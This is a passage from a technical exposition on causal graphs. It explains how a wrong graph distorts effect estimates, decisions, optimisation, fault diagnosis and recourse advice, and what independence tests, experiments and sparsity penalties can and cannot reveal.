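When training costs 0.7, the estimate of −0.3 leads to the right decision and 0.98 does not, even though −0.3 is further from the truth. The agency makes the wrong decision only when the cost lies between its estimate and the true effect, so it loses at most the error in the estimate. With any number of actions, if every estimated payoff is within ε of the truth, the chosen action is at most 2ε worse than the best one. If the best action is better than every other by more than 2ε, the agency will choose it.

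If the agency instead chooses how much training to add, its loss grows with the square of its error. Let x units of extra training cost x²/2, so that the true payoff is 0.5x − x²/2. The best choice is x = 0.5, with a payoff of 0.125. An agency that believes the effect is e chooses x = e and loses (e − 0.5)²/2 relative to the best choice. Small errors therefore do little harm: an error of 0.05 loses 1% of the benefit. An estimate of 0.98 loses 92% of it. With an estimate of −0.3, the agency cuts training below its present level and loses 0.32, which leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing.

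Two graphs can also give effects of opposite sign from the same data. *Subjective Causality in Choice* (Ellis and Thysen, 2022) gives the example of a doctor deciding whether to prescribe an Alzheimer's drug that is known to reduce plaque in the brain. The doctor has simulated records of 80 patients. Of the 40 with plaque, 40% are healthy, compared with 50% of the 40 without. A doctor who thinks that plaque causes tangles, another sign of the disease, relies on this comparison and prescribes the drug. A doctor who thinks that tangles cause plaque compares patients with the same tangle status. Among patients with tangles, 30% of those with plaque are healthy, compared with 20% of those without. Among patients without tangles, the figures are 70% and 60%. This doctor therefore concludes that plaque protects people and withholds the drug.

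### Good predictions and bad choices

A wrong graph doesn't harm prediction if it can reproduce the data and nobody changes how the data arise. For example, the training graph with Z → X reversed fits the records as well as the true graph. To predict the income of people who chose to enrol, a lender should add 0.98 per unit of training, which is what the wrong graph gives. The agency needs 0.5 because it hands out the training, but the wrong graph still gives 0.98.

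Imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions, has the same problem. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking in the next frame very well. If the driver switches between braking and not braking in 5 frames out of 100, a policy that brakes whenever the light is on matches the driver's action in 95% of frames. When that policy drives the car, the light comes on only if the policy has already braked, so the policy never starts to brake.

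De Haan and colleagues showed that giving a policy more information could make it perform worse for this reason. To fix this, they trained one policy that could follow many possible graphs, then chose among the graphs by trying them out or asking the expert. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argued that the failure is instead ordinary covariate shift, in which the inputs a policy meets in use differ from those in its training data, made worse because the policy's own actions affect its later inputs. They also found the usual benchmarks too simple to capture the harder cases. On both accounts, accuracy on recorded data does not show how a policy will behave once it is in control.

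### Choices that change the data

The economist Ran Spiegler introduced a model in 2016 of a person who makes decisions with a wrong causal graph. The person has correct long-run data and makes no statistical mistakes. To predict the result of an action a, they use the truncated factorisation, but with the parents that their own graph names:

p(x₁, …, xₙ | do(a)) = p(x₁ | assumed parents of x₁) · … · p(xₙ | assumed parents of xₙ)

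Every factor on the right is an accurate frequency, so any error in the prediction comes from the graph. The person then takes the action with the best predicted result. Their choices, and those of others who think the same way, become part of the data they consult next. In equilibrium, people's choices look best to them given the data those choices produce.

A version of Spiegler's dieting example illustrates a reversed arrow. Half of all people are healthy, and dieting has no effect on health. A chemical in the blood is high in people who are ill and not dieting, and normal in everyone else. The true graph is therefore diet → chemical ← health. People believe the graph is diet → chemical → health, so they think lowering the chemical makes them healthy.

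Let α be the share of people who diet. Nobody with a high level is healthy. Those with a normal level are the healthy half of the population plus the ill people who diet, who make up α/2. The chance of being healthy given a normal level is therefore

½ / (½ + α/2) = 1/(1 + α)

Everyone who diets has a normal level, and so do half of those who don't. The wrong graph therefore implies that dieting raises the chance of health from 1/(2(1 + α)) to 1/(1 + α), an apparent gain of 1/(2(1 + α)).

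Suppose that being healthy is worth 1 and that the effort of dieting subtracts 0.4. If nobody diets, the apparent gain from dieting is 0.5, so people start. As more ill people diet, a normal level becomes a weaker sign of health, and the apparent gain shrinks. It equals the effort when the fraction of people dieting is α = 1/(2 × 0.4) − 1 = 0.25. At that point people have no reason to change, and a quarter of them go on dieting without benefit. The average loss is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 per person. An easier diet increases this loss. If the effort is 0.3, two thirds of people diet and the average loss is 0.2.

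Directly comparing the health of dieters and non-dieters would show no difference. But people who trust the graph believe they already know how the diet works, so they have no reason to make the comparison.

Feedback limits the mistake in the dieting example, but it can also make a mistake worse. Ellis and Thysen describe a firm that believes productivity depends only on education, but the two are correlated only among majority workers, not among minority workers. The more majority workers the firm hires, the more valuable education looks in its records. If majority workers are also the better educated group, the firm then hires even more of them.

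Acting on a wrong graph sometimes produces data that correct the estimate. If the agency believes the estimate of 0.98 and expands the programme by lottery, the same regression of income on training gives 0.5 in the new records. If it instead gives everyone the same amount of training on top of what they choose, the regression still gives 0.98. A lottery would not correct the estimate of −0.3, which comes from holding skill fixed, because the analyst would hold skill fixed in the new data too. If the agency closes the programme because of that estimate, nobody gets any training, so the new records contain nothing that could correct it.

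It is less clear how often people behave like Spiegler's decision-maker. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) notes that the best-known economic applications remain largely theoretical. Economists have done little empirical work on the subject, and cognitive scientists have mostly studied how people learn the correct structure.

### Searching for good interventions

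An automated system can try an action, see the result and adjust, which gives it some protection against a wrong graph. Bayesian optimisation is designed to do this when only a few trials are practical. It fits a statistical model that estimates how the outcome depends on the settings, and how uncertain that estimate is, then uses the model to choose the next trial. *Causal* Bayesian optimisation also uses a causal graph to determine which combinations of variables are worth setting, and to turn existing observational data into a first guess at the effect of each combination.

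Huang, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Bayesian Optimization*, a survey of the field, tested what happens when one edge of the graph is wrong. They changed the graph that the methods received and left the simulated system alone. The tests covered eight benchmark problems, three budgets of trials and two performance scores, with 20 random seeds for each setting. The results list eight methods, but two of them never read the supplied graph and served as controls. The other six give 288 comparisons for each kind of error:

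| Error in one edge | Worse than with the right graph | Better | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 52% | 27% | 21% |
| Deleted | 53% | 26% | 20% |
| Reversed | 54% | 26% | 20% |

Huang and colleagues call this an illustrative pilot. The runs with the right graph were separate from those with a wrong one, so some of the improvements and declines are noise. But noise alone should produce about as many improvements as declines, and there were twice as many declines. The 288 comparisons are not independent, because both scores come from the same runs, and the percentages do not show how large the declines were.

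Added edges did harm about as often as deleted or reversed ones, which is surprising because extra edges that respect the causal order cause no bias. But an optimiser has a limited number of trials, and an extra edge can give it more combinations to try or a noisier first guess. Wrong graphs that improved results probably did so for similar reasons. Huang and colleagues suggest that a wrong graph can weaken an overconfident first guess or lead the search to a useful region by chance.

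*AgentCBO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled test. The researchers deleted one edge in each of ten benchmarks, on a path to the target from a variable the optimiser can set, and compared 20 runs on the altered graph with 20 matched runs on the intact graph. Seven of the ten deletions changed the list of candidate interventions, and five of those seven made the final result significantly worse, even after correction for testing ten deletions at once. The other three deletions had only small effects.

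Performance fell most on Rosenbrock, a standard test function recast as a causal problem. The best value found rose from −90.97 to −44.78 (lower is better), and all 20 runs were worse. On a health benchmark, the best value rose from 5.11 to 5.45, and 17 of the 20 runs were worse.

The way the optimiser uses the graph could explain these results. A few trials can correct a wrong first guess, but the optimiser never tries a combination of variables that is missing from its list. Wei and colleagues' program always keeps each single variable on the list, so deleting an edge can only remove combinations from it. The experiment does not prove this explanation, because deleting an edge can also change the first guesses.

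Wei and colleagues also define when a graph error makes no difference to the next choice. Two graphs are *routing-equivalent* if they give the optimiser the same list of candidates and the same first guesses, with everything else equal. This differs from Markov equivalence, because two Markov equivalent graphs can send the optimiser to different interventions, and two graphs that imply different independences can send it to the same one. Identical lists are not enough for routing equivalence. Wei and colleagues edited graphs from six benchmarks and found 323 pairs with identical lists, but in 44% of these the first guesses differed by more than a small threshold.

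Leaving out a real cause can help when trials are scarce. On one of the ten benchmarks, the optimiser can set three variables, B, D and E, all of which affect the target. When Wei and colleagues let it set only B, D or both, it reached a very good result in 14 of 20 runs. It never did when they gave it B and E, or D and E. A graph that wrongly omits E can therefore focus a budget of 50 steps on the most useful combination. But on the same benchmark, the single-edge deletion made the result worse in 15 of 20 runs, so the effect depends heavily on which edge is missing.

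The theory of *causal bandits* covers a simpler version of the problem, in which an algorithm picks one intervention per round and tries to minimise its total regret, the expected reward lost compared with always choosing the best intervention. In *Robust Causal Bandits for Linear Models*, Yan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) study the case where a linear model's coefficients deviate from their usual values in some rounds. They prove that the regret of earlier algorithms can keep growing at a constant rate when as few as T^(1/(2L)) of the T rounds deviate, where L is the length of the longest causal path. If that path has three arrows, as in the training graph, this is on the order of ten rounds out of a total of one million.

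Their own algorithm keeps total regret growing at roughly √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, provided that the total deviation grows more slowly than √T. This protects against occasional disturbances, but an arrow missing from the graph would count as a deviation in every round. The total deviation would then grow roughly in proportion to T, far above that limit.

### Finding the cause of a fault

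Engineers also use causal graphs to diagnose failures. In root-cause analysis, they compare data from before and after a failure to find which equations changed. If the graph is right and there are no hidden common causes, they can check each variable separately. A variable is a root cause if its distribution *given its direct causes* has changed.

Suppose a publicity campaign raises everyone's motivation by one unit in the training example. Training, skill and income all rise too, but only the equation for motivation has changed. An analyst whose graph lacks Z → X sees a rise in training with nothing in the graph to explain it, and reports two root causes instead of one. (A stricter method would return no answer here, because a graph without that arrow cannot reproduce the correlation between motivation and training.)

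Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conditional Independence*, prove a general version of this for systems that may have hidden common causes. They call a set of variables a solution if changing only those variables' equations can reproduce the data from both before and after the failure. Adding edges to a graph lets it reproduce more distributions, so any solution for the sparser graph is also a solution for the denser one. The denser graph's smallest solution is therefore never larger than the sparser graph's.

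The example has three variables, W, X and Z, and the true root causes are W and X. The sparse graph lacks an edge that would carry the change on to Z, so the only solution is all three variables, wrongly including Z. With the dense graph, W alone can be a solution for some data, missing X. This can happen when the graph includes a hidden common cause of W and X, because a change in W's equation can then alter how X appears to depend on W. An engineer might therefore repair a working part when using the sparse graph, or leave a faulty part in place when using the dense one.

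Missing edges did more harm than extra ones when Rahman and colleagues ran their method on 100 simulated datasets with six measured variables, three of which were root causes. With the correct graph, the method found exactly the right three in 88% of cases in one run and 84% in another. With 50% spurious edges added, the rate was still 84%. Deleting half of all the edges reduced it to 76%, a statistically significant drop, although the best rival method reached only 65%. The method therefore still works fairly well with a bad graph, at least at this size. The theorem only determines which sets are possible solutions, and an algorithm that ranks the variables can still put the right ones first.

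### Advice for one person

Algorithmic recourse is advice to someone whom an automated system has turned down, such as a loan applicant, on what to change to be accepted. It is harder than estimating an average effect, because the advice has to work for that person. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that even the right graph is not enough to guarantee success in general. If the recommended change affects any other variable, a guarantee also requires knowing the true equations, regardless of the amount or type of data available.

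The proof uses two models with the same graph. In both, a hidden noise term takes each whole number from 0 to K with equal probability, and under certain conditions it determines a person's score. In the first model the score equals the noise term, and in the second it equals K minus the noise term. Every score is equally likely in both models, so they give identical results in observational data and in every possible experiment. But for a person whose noise term must have been 0, the first model predicts a score of 0 after the recommended change and the second predicts K.

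Karimi and colleagues therefore aim for a high probability of success instead of a guarantee. They average over many possible equations or use the average effect among similar people. In their tests on synthetic and semi-synthetic loan data, methods that relied on a single fitted model often gave advice that failed or required more effort than necessary. The researchers assume throughout that the graph is known.

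Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*. In their example, the data cannot show whether a mortgage applicant's savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The action that leads to approval with the least effort under each graph fails if the other graph is true. Changing both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under both graphs.

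Sometimes no action works under every graph. Suppose the lender looks only at savings and the applicant can change only debt. Paying off debt can help if debt affects savings, but if savings affect debt instead, no change to the debt will alter the decision. Li and colleagues constructed a deliberately difficult case with 20 variables and 20 possible graphs, in which the applicant can change only one variable. When they required the advice to work under 60% of the graphs, their method found an action for all 100 simulated applicants. It found one for 95 applicants when they required 80%, and for 38 when they required 90%.

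In a larger test with 1,000 simulated applicants, relaxing the requirement raised the number who received advice from 341 to 436, but reduced the number for whom the advice worked from 251 to 184. The success rate among those who received advice therefore fell from 74% to 42%.

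## Can data show that the graph is wrong?

Li and colleagues had to allow for several graphs because their data were not enough to tell them apart, but data can still rule some graphs out. The independences that a graph implies are its *testable implications*, and if one of them does not hold in the data, the graph is wrong. These implications come from missing arrows, since an arrow allows an effect of any size, even a tiny one. Independence tests therefore cannot rule out a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables.

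### Three graphs that pass the same test

The training graph's only testable implication is that motivation (Z) and skill (M) are independent given training (X). Reversing just the arrow X → M makes X a collider between Z and M, so the new graph implies that motivation and skill are independent in the whole population. Their actual correlation is 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. A standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect this correlation 80% of the time with only 22 people.

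The earlier table listed eleven mistakes in this graph. With enough data on every variable, independence tests would catch eight of them. They would miss the reversed Z → X, the added Z → M and the omission of motivation. The added arrow does no harm, but the other two mistakes each give an effect of 0.98 instead of 0.5. A failed test doesn't mean the estimate is wrong. The tests catch all five missing arrows, but parent adjustment still gives the right effect with four of those five graphs.

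The training graph and its two Markov equivalents all pass. They differ only in the arrows between Z, X and M.

| Arrows between Z, X and M | Routes from training to income | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Z → X → M | Direct, through skill | −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5 |
| X → Z and X → M | Direct, through skill, through motivation | −0.3 + 0.8 + 0.48 = 0.98 |
| M → X → Z | Direct, through motivation | −0.3 + 0.48 = 0.18 |

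Income has the same three causes in every graph, so regressing income on them always gives the same coefficients. A graph with X → Z adds a false route through motivation, which contributes 0.48 to the estimated effect, and a graph with M → X omits the route through skill.

Parent adjustment gives the same three numbers. In the third graph, for example, skill is the only parent of training, so the analyst regresses income on training and skill. Once training is known, skill provides no further information about motivation, so people with training X have average motivation 0.8X, whatever their skill. Substituting this into the income equation gives 0.8M + (−0.3 + 0.48)X, so the coefficient on training is 0.18.

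With linear equations and Gaussian noise, all three graphs can reproduce the joint distribution exactly, so more data would not help an analyst choose among the graphs or the effects they imply. The analyst could instead report the whole range of effects.

If nobody has measured motivation, the data contain no independence to test. Each pair of variables among training, skill and income is statistically dependent, whether or not the third is held fixed. A graph with only these three variables and an arrow between each pair therefore fits the data perfectly and gives 0.98.

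### The causal hierarchy theorem

This problem is general. Pearl's hierarchy sorts causal questions into three layers: seeing (which things go together), doing (what an intervention would change) and imagining (what would have happened to someone if they had acted differently). Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. It states that for almost every SCM, complete knowledge of one layer does not determine everything in the layer above.

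"Almost" here means that the exceptions have measure zero, so an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. One exception is an SCM in which X is a coin flip and Y always copies X. In that case, experiments and records together determine every answer about what would have happened.

But every SCM, without exception, has the same observational distribution as another SCM in which interventions have different effects. If the measured variables are statistically dependent, the second model can have a single hidden cause that affects them all, while no measured variable affects any other. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes this result as a formal version of the rule that correlation never implies causation without further assumptions.

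Even independent variables can hide an effect. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example that amounts to four equally common types of patient:

| Takes the drug | Recovers | Would recover with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | No | Yes |

In the records, half of the patients who take the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't, so the drug appears useless. If everyone took it, three quarters would recover. It would help only the patients in the last row, none of whom take it.

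Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference from records is still possible despite the theorem. The theorem covers all SCMs with the same observed variables, and an analyst who knows something about the graph can exclude many of them. In the training example, knowing that people's motivation was fixed before they enrolled excludes both false graphs. Time-stamped data can supply this kind of knowledge, but Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) note in *One Thing Leads to Another* that a cause and its effect can appear simultaneous if measurements are too far apart.

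### Faithfulness

Most discovery algorithms also assume *faithfulness*, which means that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. This assumption lets them draw conclusions about the graph when they find that two variables are independent. Without it, two variables could be independent even though one causes the other, because the effects along two paths between them cancel out.

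The version of the training programme that recruits the least motivated people comes close to this, since the slope in its records is only 0.02. If the effect of motivation on income were 0.625 instead of 0.6, the slope would be exactly zero, and the PC algorithm would delete the edge between training and income.

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation requires a coincidence between coefficients, which has probability zero if they come from a smooth distribution. This argument is less convincing for systems designed to cancel disturbances, such as a thermostat that keeps a room at the same temperature whatever the weather.

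Near-cancellation is the more common problem, because a finite sample may not be enough to distinguish it from exact cancellation. With a slope of 0.02, training and income have a correlation of about 0.019. A test on 1,000 people would miss this about nine times out of ten, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 22,000 people. If the effect of motivation were 0.62, the same detection rate would take about 560,000 people. The required sample size grows without limit as the effect approaches 0.625.

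Faithfulness alone cannot give a guarantee for a fixed sample size because, whatever the sample size, some faithful models are too close to unfaithful ones for the sample to separate them. An algorithm is *pointwise consistent* if, for each model, its chance of error falls to zero as the sample grows. It is *uniformly consistent* if one sample size can make the chance of error small for all models at once. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) cites a 2003 result by Robins, Scheines, Spirtes and Wasserman that PC and many other algorithms are pointwise but not uniformly consistent under faithfulness.

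In the original training example, two associations between motivation and skill also nearly cancel. Motivated people tend to have more skill because they train more, but among people with the same income, those with more motivation need less skill to reach it. The correlation between motivation and skill given income is therefore only −0.10, which a test on 400 people misses nearly half the time.

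PC may then delete the edge between motivation and skill for the wrong reason. The correct reason is that the two are independent given training, but if PC tests income first, it may record them as independent given income instead. Even if all its other tests are correct, its rules for directing edges then swap the roles of training and income. In the resulting graph, income causes training, which implies that training has no effect on income.

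### How often is faithfulness too weak?

In *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, Zhang and Spirtes propose a stronger assumption, *λ-strong faithfulness*, that makes uniform consistency possible. It requires every partial correlation (the correlation that remains after linear adjustment for other variables) to be larger than λ in absolute value, unless the graph forces it to be zero. They argue that an assumption of this kind is close to necessary when researchers have little background knowledge.

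Uhler and colleagues measured how often it fails in random linear models with 10 variables, each connected to two others on average, and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The last column below gives the number of people needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of λ at the 5% significance level.

| λ | Models that fail | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nearly all | About 800 |
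| 0.01 | About 90% | About 80,000 |
| 0.001 | About 70% | About 8 million |

Even with data on millions of people, most of these models contain at least one dependence that a test could easily miss. The problem gets worse with more variables or more edges. When Uhler and colleagues excluded small coefficients, far fewer sparse models had this problem, but excluding them made little difference for dense models, which have more paths whose effects can cancel out.

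These figures overstate how often an algorithm would go wrong, because an algorithm doesn't need to use every partial correlation. But the failure rate fell only slightly when Uhler and colleagues counted only partial correlations between directly connected variables and limited how many other variables to adjust for. The figures also assume that the coefficients are uniformly distributed, which may not be true in real systems.

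Uhler and colleagues point out that if the causal order is known, cancellation between paths no longer matters, because the analyst needs to test only whether each possible arrow has a non-zero coefficient. Even a rough timeline of events may therefore help more than a much larger sample.

### The limits of independence tests

The sample sizes above assume linear equations and Gaussian noise, so that testing for conditional independence only means checking whether a partial correlation is zero. Without assumptions about the distribution, there is no useful test of conditional independence.

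Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, study tests of whether A and B are independent given a continuous variable C. Suppose a test wrongly rejects independence at most 5% of the time for *every* continuous distribution in which the independence holds. They prove that it then also rejects independence at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which A and B are dependent given C, however large the sample. Such a test is no better at detecting dependence than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

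Testing whether A and B are independent, without holding C fixed, does not have this problem. A researcher can shuffle the values of B among people and see how strong an association arises by chance. To hold C fixed, they would have to shuffle only among people with the same value of C, but if C is continuous, no two people share a value. If C has only two values, shuffling within each group works.

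Every useful test therefore relies on some assumption about the distribution. Shah and Peters propose a test whose assumption is easier to judge. It predicts A and B separately from C with any suitable regression method, then checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. It mainly requires the product of the two mean squared prediction errors to shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. However, the test cannot detect a dependence that leaves the errors uncorrelated.

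### Checking a graph against real data

The simplest check is to test whether each variable, given its parents in the graph, is independent of the other variables it does not affect, and to count the failures. At a 5% significance level, about one in 20 tests should fail by chance even if the graph is right, but the tests' true false-alarm rate is usually unknown.

In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) ran this check on three graphs that they treat as correct. The failure rates were 8% for a network of 11 proteins, 22% for a cloud-computing system with 39 services, and 50% for a graph of the fuel consumption of cars. They attribute such failures to hidden common causes and unreliable tests, among other things. A failure rate of 50% could also mean that the accepted graph is wrong.

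They therefore compare the graph with randomly relabelled versions of itself:

1. Count how many of the graph's implied independences fail in the data.
2. Shuffle the variable names among the nodes, keeping the arrows in place, and count the failures again. Repeat this many times (1,000 in their simulations).
3. Find the share of shuffled graphs that have no more failures than the original. If it is above 5%, the graph is no better than a random one, and the test rejects it.
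4. Also find the share of shuffled graphs that are Markov equivalent to the original. If this is above 5%, the graph implies too little for the test to be informative.

The training graph fails the last step. Its four node names can be arranged in 24 ways, and two of these arrangements imply that motivation and skill are independent given training. One is the original, and the other is M → X → Z, the graph that gives an effect of 0.18. Two out of 24 is 8%, so the test could not meaningfully reject the graph at the 5% level.

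Passing the test means only that the graph fits better than most random relabellings, and Eulig and colleagues call such a graph "corroborated (but not verified)". A graph with many errors can still pass. In their simulations, the test rejected damaged graphs across all settings only when they had at least 1.5 edge errors per true edge, although this was at a stricter 1% threshold. On the three real datasets, half an error per true edge was enough for rejection at the 5% level.

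Eulig and colleagues concede that the test may seem easy to pass, but on the protein data, the graphs from two of three discovery algorithms were not significantly better than random. Passing would also have been weak evidence for these graphs, because the algorithms may have built them using the same independences that the test checks.

*Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2023) instead checks the discovery algorithm, by running it on several overlapping subsets of the variables and looking for contradictions. Suppose that in one subset, A and C are independent but both are associated with B. The PC algorithm concludes that B is their common effect, so A → B. In another subset, B and D are independent but both are associated with A, so PC concludes that B → A. The two conclusions cannot both be right. Collecting more data would not remove the contradiction if these independences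 hold in the whole population.

This check could catch the mistake in the training example with 400 people, where PC drew arrows from both motivation and skill to training. A second run on only these three variables would usually find motivation and skill independent given training, which cannot happen if training is their common effect.

Faller and colleagues prove that if the algorithm's assumptions hold for every subset, contradictions disappear with enough data. A contradiction therefore means that an assumption is false or the sample is too small. It does not show that any particular graph is wrong, and the graph for the full set of variables could still be correct.

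Finding no contradictions is weaker evidence than finding one. Faller and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that orders the variables by a simple statistic, draws every arrow in that order and adds a hidden common cause for every pair. Its graphs never contradict each other, because they do not determine the effect of any intervention. Consistency is stronger evidence when an algorithm's graphs are specific enough that they could have conflicted.

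### What benchmarks can show

Researchers rarely know the true graph behind real data, so they mostly compare discovery algorithms on simulated data. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, show how much the choice of simulation can affect the result. They compared two algorithms using 50-variable graphs and 1,000 samples. FLOP finds a class of Markov equivalent graphs, from which they picked one at random. DirectLiNGAM also determines the edge directions, using non-Gaussian noise.

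On random graphs with an average of four or fewer parents per variable, FLOP came closer to the true graph than DirectLiNGAM, even though the noise met DirectLiNGAM's requirements. Random graphs usually have few equivalents, so choosing among them at random adds little error. DirectLiNGAM did better on chains without colliders, which have 50 equivalents. FLOP also became less accurate on denser random graphs.

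Simulations can also contain accidental clues to the causal order. In many benchmarks, variables later in the order have larger variances, so sorting them by variance recovers much of it. Rescaling the variables can remove this clue, but Kugler and colleagues show that one rescaling method also restricts the coefficients to a range where near-cancellation is more likely. They suspect that no benchmark can avoid this kind of trade-off.

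They argue more broadly that the field has no shared standard for choosing between untestable assumptions. Faithfulness is the usual starting point, but a version based only on partial correlations identifies the same class of graphs, and neither assumption implies the other. Proofs of pointwise consistency don't settle the choice either, because any algorithm can gain this property by also running an older consistent algorithm and returning whichever graph scores better.

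Kugler and colleagues want researchers to state their assumptions, weaken them step by step until a method fails, and report where that happens. They do not say which assumptions to prefer, so their paper would not help an analyst choose between the three training graphs, but it gives a good reason to discount a benchmark result unless the simulated systems resemble the real one.

### What an experiment adds

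A lottery for training can separate the three graphs, because they predict different changes per unit of training:

| Arrows between Z, X and M | Motivation | Skill | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z → X → M (true) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| X → Z and X → M | 0.8 | 1 | 0.98 |
| M → X → Z | 0.8 | 0 | 0.18 |

The lottery helps even if nobody has measured motivation. The graph with only training, skill and income predicts that income will rise by 0.98 per unit of training, but in the lottery it rises by 0.5. If the records are large enough to estimate the 0.98 accurately, and training varies as much in the lottery as it did before, about 50 people would usually be enough to detect the difference. The difference shows that something besides the effect of training links training and income in the records, but not that this is motivation.

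A single randomised intervention does not reveal every error in the graph. Assigning training by lottery removes the arrows into training, so the analyst cannot tell from the results whether the graph was missing Z → X. The analyst needs the original records to check for that arrow.

A lottery also gives the total effect of training without showing how training produces it. Suppose motivation is unmeasured, and the analyst thinks skill raises income by 0.8 and training directly lowers it by 0.3. In a rival model, skill has no effect on income, training directly raises it by 0.5, and a hidden talent raises both skill and income. With suitable coefficients, the two models predict the same results for every lottery that assigns only training. Their predictions differ on whether a different way of teaching the same skill would raise anyone's income.

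A zero effect also does not prove that there are no arrows. If the direct effect of training were −0.8, it would exactly cancel the benefit through skill, and average income would not change in the lottery. A second experiment that set people's skill directly would reveal the cancellation, because income would rise by 0.8 per unit of skill. In the rival model with hidden talent, the same experiment would leave income unchanged.

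## What does a sparsity penalty fix, and what does it break?

When several graphs fit the data and no experiment is possible, analysts often prefer the simplest graph. A sparsity penalty automates this preference by adding a term for complexity to the measure of fit. Graph searches penalise each arrow, while regression methods penalise each predictor or the size of its coefficient. Methods that combine data from several environments, such as different hospitals, penalise each equation that changes between them.

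### What each method minimises

A common way to charge for arrows is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which gives each graph the score

BIC = −2 log L + k log n

L is the highest likelihood the graph can reach on the data, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of people. Lower scores are better. In a linear model each arrow adds one coefficient, so an arrow stays only if it lowers −2 log L by more than log n.

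This rule sets a minimum strength for an arrow. Let r be the sample partial correlation between the two variables, given the other parents of the effect. Adding the arrow multiplies the unexplained variance of the effect by 1 − r², which lowers −2 log L by −n log(1 − r²). The arrow therefore stays if

r² > 1 − n^(−1/n)

With 500 people, r has to be above about 0.11 in absolute value.

Finding the graph with the best score is slow, because the number of acyclic graphs explodes as variables are added. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, replaced the search over graphs with an optimisation over numbers. Their algorithm, NOTEARS, puts the coefficients in a matrix W, where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from variable i to variable j. It then minimises

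(1/2n) · ‖T − TW‖² + λ · Σ |wᵢⱼ|, subject to tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0

T is the data table, with n rows and d columns. The first term is the squared error from predicting each variable from its parents, and the second is an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each coefficient. The constraint rules out loops. W ∘ W is W with every entry squared, and the trace of its exponential equals d plus a weighted count of the routes from a variable back to itself. The constraint requires this count to be 0, and two arrows of strength 0.5 pointing in opposite directions between the same two variables would make it about 0.06. After the optimisation, NOTEARS deletes every arrow weaker than a chosen threshold.

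Unlike a penalty on the number of arrows, an L1 penalty shrinks the coefficients of the arrows it keeps. In a regression on one predictor with variance 1, it moves the coefficient towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.1, a coefficient of 0.8 becomes 0.7 and one of 0.08 becomes 0. The *lasso* applies this penalty to a single regression, and researchers use it to pick control variables from a long list.

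With several environments, the objective can be

−log L + λ · (number of equations that differ between environments)

where L is the likelihood of all the data together. Some methods set a maximum number of changed equations instead. This objective places no charge on arrows, so a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables can still score well.

### When is the sparsest graph the true one?

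An extra arrow never makes the fit worse, so without a penalty the best-fitting graph joins every pair of variables. With 12 variables in a known order and no real effects, that graph would have 66 false arrows. With BIC and 500 people, each false arrow has about a 1.3% chance of being kept, so on average fewer than one would remain. Removing false arrows can also make an estimate more precise, as removing the one from motivation to skill does for the path method.

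*Learning directed acyclic graphs based on sparsest permutations* (Raskutti and Uhler, 2013) gives the exact condition under which a preference for few arrows leads to the true graph or one equivalent to it, given enough data that every independence test is correct. A graph fits the data if every independence it implies holds in the data. The condition, called the *sparsest Markov representation assumption*, is that every fitting graph outside the true graph's equivalence class has more arrows than the true graph.

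Raskutti and Uhler's algorithm goes through every possible order of the variables. For each order, it draws an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one if the two are dependent given all the other variables that come before the later one. It then returns the graph or graphs with the fewest arrows. They prove that it finds the true equivalence class if and only if their assumption holds. Without further information, no algorithm that relies on independences can succeed under a weaker assumption, because the data would give no reason to choose the true graph over another that fits with as few arrows.

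The training example has four variables, which can be ordered in 24 ways. Twenty of these orders give a graph with six arrows. The other four give the training graph or one of its two Markov equivalents, each with five arrows. Counting arrows therefore narrows the effect to 0.5, 0.98 or 0.18, but can't narrow it further because all three graphs have the same number of arrows.

The assumption is strictly weaker than faithfulness. In Raskutti and Uhler's example, the true graph is A → B → C → D with a further arrow from A to D. Two paths happen to cancel, so A and B are independent given D, and an algorithm that deletes an arrow after any such finding would wrongly delete A → B. But the true graph has four arrows, and every graph that fits the distribution from outside its equivalence class has at least five, so choosing the sparsest graph still identifies the correct class.

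Other cancellations do make the search fail. In the version of the programme that recruits the least motivated people, setting the effect of motivation at 0.625 makes training and income exactly uncorrelated. If the data contain only motivation, training and income, the true graph has three arrows. A wrong graph, in which training and income both cause motivation, fits with two and implies that training has no effect on income. If the data also include skill, both graphs need five arrows, and Raskutti and Uhler count such a tie as a failure.

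Checking every order of the variables is practical only for small problems. Twelve variables have about 479 million orders, and Raskutti and Uhler's simulations stopped at eight variables. Larger problems need shortcuts, which may miss the sparsest graph.

### Losing a weak arrow

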